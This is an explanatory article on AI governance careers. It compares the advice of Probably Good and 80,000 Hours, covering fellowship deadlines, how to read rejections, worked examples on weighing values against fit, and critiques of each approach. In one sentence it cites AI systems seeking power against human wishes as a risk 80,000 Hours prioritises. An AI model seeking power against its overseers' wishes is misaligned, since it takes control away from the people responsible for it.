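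Timing can rule people out as easily as a lack of ability. Applications for the Washington winter fellowship closed on 12 July 2026, six months before it starts. GovAI's summer fellowships in London and Washington run from 7 June to 27 August 2027, and applications closed on 22 November. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) advises people who find nothing open to fill in expression-of-interest forms, which nearly every programme has. A few deadlines are still to come. Larkin lists 15 January for the Impact AI Fellowship at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, and 80,000 Hours lists 1 February 2027 for a congressional fellowship from the American Mathematical Society.

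A placement is harder to interpret than a brief because it tests the office as well as the person. A fellow who is miserable for three months in Washington may be unsuited to policy, or may have had a supervisor who cancelled every meeting. It helps to ask whether other people under the same supervisor were unhappy, and whether the fellow enjoyed the work itself when the supervisor was away. If the same complaint comes up in a second office under a different manager, it is much more likely to be about the work. An enjoyable placement needs the same scrutiny, because a generous mentor can make almost any job pleasant for a summer.

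### What a rejection shows

Admission to a selective programme is an imperfect test of fit because it also depends on the competition. GovAI's full-time fellowships attract nearly 20,000 applications a year and accept more than 100 people, according to GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026). That is about 0.5% of applications, although one person may submit several. Larkin repeats higher estimates for programmes elsewhere, with acceptance rates of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes and about 20% for part-time remote ones, but these mainly concern technical safety research.

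Acceptance by a very selective programme is much stronger evidence of whether someone suits the work than rejection is. Suppose 1,000 of GovAI's 20,000 applicants would do the work well, and GovAI identifies them perfectly but has only 100 places. Before the decision, a typical applicant has a 5% chance of being suitable. Acceptance raises that to 100%, but rejection lowers it only to about 4.5%, because 900 of the 19,900 rejected applicants are suitable. Real selectors make mistakes, which weakens both kinds of evidence, but acceptance is still far more informative.

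Competition still matters, because fit is a comparison with other people. If hundreds of rejected applicants would have been excellent, each would have added less by taking a place than they might have hoped. But this comparison applies to that fellowship, not the whole field. State legislatures and small nonprofits may attract far fewer of the same applicants.

Some applicants are rejected for reasons other than ability. BlueDot Impact turns away about 75% of applicants to its Frontier AI Governance course and says that most of them applied to the wrong course rather than being bad candidates. The course covers how governments and others should handle the most capable AI systems, so it doesn't suit someone who wants to learn corporate AI governance.

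The stage at which an application fails is more informative than the rejection alone. GovAI starts with a written application and, for some candidates, a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. A paid work test follows, then an interview and reference checks. GovAI looks for clear writing and sound reasoning, relevant expertise, good judgement about which questions to pursue, and openness to feedback. Someone who reached the interview has done well on a sample of the work against strong competition, and should probably keep applying. Someone who fails several work tests at different organisations has more reason to doubt that the work suits them.

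Thirty refusals, the number of applications at Probably Good's checkpoint, are by themselves a poor reason to give up on AI governance. A person with a 3% chance at each of 30 programmes would have a 40% chance of getting into none of them, if the results were independent. After 30 refusals, it makes sense to change the applications or aim for less competitive roles.

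## How does Probably Good's advice differ from that of 80,000 Hours?

Replying to forum readers in 2023, Probably Good said that both organisations wanted to get more people into impactful careers and differed mostly in emphasis. 80,000 Hours focused more on longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority), existential risks (those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and AI. Probably Good aimed to cover more cause areas and to give more weight to moral uncertainty and "worldview diversification", which means spreading effort across several reasonable moral views instead of backing only the one that looks best. It therefore concentrated more on information and decision-making tools than on final conclusions.

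Probably Good said that it tended to send committed longtermists to 80,000 Hours, because 80,000 Hours had specialised in the causes they cared about. In another reply, Probably Good said that being different wasn't its main aim, and that a field this large needed several teams. 80,000 Hours has narrowed its focus a lot since then, so the two organisations now differ more than these replies suggest. Probably Good has no profile on AI governance, so this section can only compare their general approaches.

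### Why 80,000 Hours puts AI first

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years its programmes varied in how much attention they gave it. That changed with its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The organisation argued that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that few people were working on its risks, and that anyone who wanted to influence it should act before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. It admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

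80,000 Hours said the change meant it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, though it would keep its old articles online. About 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 had focused on AI, and staff expected to raise the share to around 80%. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) considered AI issues the most pressing "by a considerable margin". Its examples were AI systems that seek power against human wishes, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats made worse by AI.

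In early 2026 the organisation revised its forecast. It had previously written of AGI by 2030, but now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than earlier, and gave neither period a probability above 50%. It kept the same strategy, which is reasonable if the argument only requires AGI to be plausible within a decade. The ranking is therefore unlikely to change much when forecasts shift by a few years.

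Its advice on governance has broadened over time. An early review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, suggested jobs in the White House, the Pentagon and Chinese think tanks. Its successor, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, divides the field into six kinds of work:

- government work
- research on AI policy and strategy
- work in industry
- advocacy and lobbying
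- third-party auditing and evaluation
- international work and coordination

80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists a 2024 update to its AI governance review. That year, the organisation also moved governance above technical safety research in its career ranking. Its current case for governance relies heavily on timing and on a shortage of people who can turn an agreed aim into a workable rule. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused career paths, starting with governance and policy. The site's menu still included global health, climate change and factory farming among seven "core problems".

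### What each offers someone interested in AI governance

80,000 Hours grades careers, labelling both technical governance and US government work on AI "Recommended", which means that either may be the best option for someone well suited to it. It gives *AI safety advocacy* the weaker label "Sometimes recommended", for people whose fit is especially good. Both labels depend on fit, so they are less rigid than a simple ranking. The highlights on Probably Good's job board apply only to individual vacancies and don't rank AI policy against other fields, such as health policy.

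80,000 Hours goes into much more depth than Probably Good, whose policy guide is only an introduction. In its review of US government work, 80,000 Hours names the congressional committees worth targeting and warns that one House subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title deals mostly with copyright and patents. It also picks out five states, including California and, less obviously, Texas and Florida. A newcomer could waste months without this kind of detail.

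Readers outside the United States may find the two closer in usefulness. 80,000 Hours has a separate review of China-related work, and its list of research organisations includes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the UK government. But for an Indian graduate considering the civil service in Delhi, Probably Good's profile of civil service careers in low- and middle-income countries could be more useful than 80,000 Hours' detailed coverage of Congress.

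80,000 Hours is more explicit than Probably Good about how this work can go wrong. It considers US government jobs more likely to cause accidental harm than most other governance paths, and it has recommended few jobs at the Department of Defense partly for that reason. It advises people to rule out actions that might have a big negative effect, learn from others in the field before acting, and take on projects that match their abilities. None of the four parts that Probably Good announced for its policy guide is about harm.

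Research carries a different risk. In 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, several experts warn that much of the work may turn out to be useless, and that it is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a paper affected a policy. The review's main success story is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that began studying AI export controls and cybersecurity in 2019, when few policymakers were interested. Its researchers later testified to Congress, and its founding director went on to advise the president. The example shows that early research can influence policy, but 80,000 Hours chose it already knowing that it had succeeded.

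The advising services differ too. Hautala and JDBauman (2025), in *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, compiled a directory of them with help from career advisers:

| | 80,000 Hours | Probably Good |
|---|---|---|
| People advised each year | 1,400–1,600 | About 500, uncertain and rising |
| Usual format | One call, with introductions and resources | One meeting and follow-ups |
| Main strength | Knowledge of AI and contacts with employers | Tools and support across causes |

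Advisers at the organisations helped write the directory, so the last row may be closer to self-description than to an outside assessment.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, its advisers are most helpful to people who care about welfare over the long term, are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress, and hope to work on one of its priority problems. An automated system helps screen applications and sometimes decides on them without staff review. Anyone can use the organisation's experimental AI adviser without applying. In a reply under *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of advising said the team would still talk to people about all its top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants who weren't mainly interested in AI.

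80,000 Hours can also refer people directly to employers. According to its *Half-year update*, in the last quarter of 2025 its headhunters found 647 people whom hiring managers had not known about but went on to contact. Probably Good has paused its own, much smaller referral programme.

### Does the priority on AI depend on longtermism?

In its May 2026 article on AI, Probably Good, like 80,000 Hours, considered human-level systems very plausible within a decade. But 80,000 Hours reorganised itself around that belief, while Probably Good published the article alongside others on subjects such as farmed animals.

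Much of the argument is about moral assumptions. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' forum announcement of its new strategy, zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, argued that putting existential risk first seems to require longtermism and perhaps "fanatical" views, which let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh all other considerations. Others objected that people can want to stop AI from killing their children without a theory about future generations. That objection shows that AI risk matters, but someone choosing a career also needs to know whether extra work on it does more good than extra work on malaria or factory farming.

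An example with invented numbers shows how longtermism can settle the question. A $100 million programme lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, and a health charity that can save a life for $5,000 is the better choice. If 20 billion future people who would otherwise never exist also count, the programme saves 28,000 lives at about $3,600 each and becomes the better choice. It would also be the better choice without counting future people if it were three times as effective, because it would then save lives at about $4,200 each.

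Longtermism isn't necessary for putting AI first, but it makes the case much easier. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours took a similar position in the discussion, writing that the risks are high enough to justify the priority without fanaticism, though doing so may require some concern for future beings. Someone who rejects longtermism should ask for stronger evidence that a career in AI policy would reduce the risk.

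### How values change the choice

Two readers, A and B, are choosing between AI policy and health policy. Both have a fit of 0.5 for AI policy and 1.5 for health policy, where 1 is the average for people doing the work. A thinks AI risk is ten times as important as global health and gives them weights of 10 and 1. B gives both a weight of 1. Multiplying weight by fit gives these scores:

| | AI policy | Health policy | Better choice |
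|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 5 | 1.5 | AI policy |
| Reader B | 0.5 | 1.5 | Health policy |

A and B should choose differently despite having identical abilities. The better choice changes at a weight of 3, so A could be quite wrong about the importance of AI and still choose correctly. Telling both to work on the most pressing problem would mislead B, and telling both to follow their strengths would mislead A.

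The product leaves out the person who would otherwise get the job. If that person is average, A's contribution in AI policy is 10 × (0.5 − 1), or −5, and in health policy it is 0.5. A should then choose health policy, despite caring ten times as much about AI. The original score of 5 applies only if the post would otherwise stay empty. The shortage of qualified people that 80,000 Hours reports in technical governance therefore matters a lot to someone like A, who would be a below-average hire.

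It also leaves out harm. If A's AI job had a 40% chance of doing as much damage as it would otherwise do good, its expected value would fall from 5 to 1, below the 1.5 for health policy. A also has more than two options. For example, A's knowledge of health might be valuable in preventing engineered pandemics, which 80,000 Hours counts as part of its AI work where AI raises the risk. If A gave that work a weight of 5 and had a fit of 1.2, it would score 6, more than either original choice.

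Moral uncertainty is harder to handle. Suppose B comes to think there is a 25% chance that A is right about the weights. B's average weight for AI becomes 3.25, which gives AI policy a score of 1.6 and puts it narrowly ahead. AI policy then comes out ahead because of a view B thinks is probably wrong, since that view gives AI such a high weight. Worldview diversification is meant to prevent this. A funder can diversify easily by dividing a budget, but one person can't easily spend a quarter of a career in AI policy and the rest in health. Probably Good can diversify across the people it advises, but B would still not know which job to take.

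### Objections to both approaches

Advice that is open to many values gives little direction to people who haven't chosen a cause. Chana Messinger, then new to 80,000 Hours, wrote in the discussion of its strategy that an organisation whose job includes communicating important things shouldn't let its audience miss the biggest one. Koehler added that careers differ so much in impact, partly because of the cause people choose, that it was worth stating a strong view even if doing so shrank the audience.

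Probably Good argues that deep uncertainty makes final conclusions less trustworthy, so people need tools for reaching their own. This approach works better for moral questions than for factual ones. An adviser has no special authority over how much a graduate should care about future generations, but a graduate is poorly placed to forecast AI progress, so leaving the forecast to them doesn't help them much. Probably Good could give its own probabilities for the factual questions and still leave the moral ones open, as its article on AI partly does.

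A firm ranking has the opposite problem: people may follow it without noticing that they disagree with its premises. An organiser of the University of Chicago's effective altruism group wrote that the group was already uneasy about presenting 80,000 Hours to students as a source of advice on all kinds of careers, and would probably stop sending newcomers there. Another commenter called such referrals "a bit of a bait and switch". A third thought the change was an improvement, because people can make an informed choice only if an organisation advocates openly instead of merely appearing neutral.

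The third commenter is right about honesty, as long as people see the premises before the recommendation. Staff at 80,000 Hours also pointed out that the general career guide would remain available and that they don't think everyone should work on AI. The edition scheduled for May 2026 kept its general focus but added two chapters on AI, which include the case for treating AI as the most pressing issue.

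Critics also accused 80,000 Hours of treating the comparison of causes as finished. Koehler replied that people and organisations have always needed to choose an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but many people come to a careers adviser because they haven't chosen one yet.

Narrowing the advice could also bring fewer people into AI work. Romain, who managed the French translation of the career guide, found effective altruism while searching for general advice on doing good and thought a site about AI careers would have put him off. He later gave the largest part of his donations to AI. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink but hoped a more urgent message would attract others, such as older people. We can't tell from one person's experience which effect is larger.

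People who reject the ranking can still use much of the advice. A lawyer who wants to stop biased hiring software needs to know which committee controls a bill just as much as someone worried about extinction does. The "Recommended" label and parts of the advice on harm are less useful to that lawyer, because they reflect 80,000 Hours' view of which problems matter most. For example, 80,000 Hours warns government staff that colleagues who don't prioritise AI safety may pull their work away from that goal, but that might not be a loss for the lawyer.
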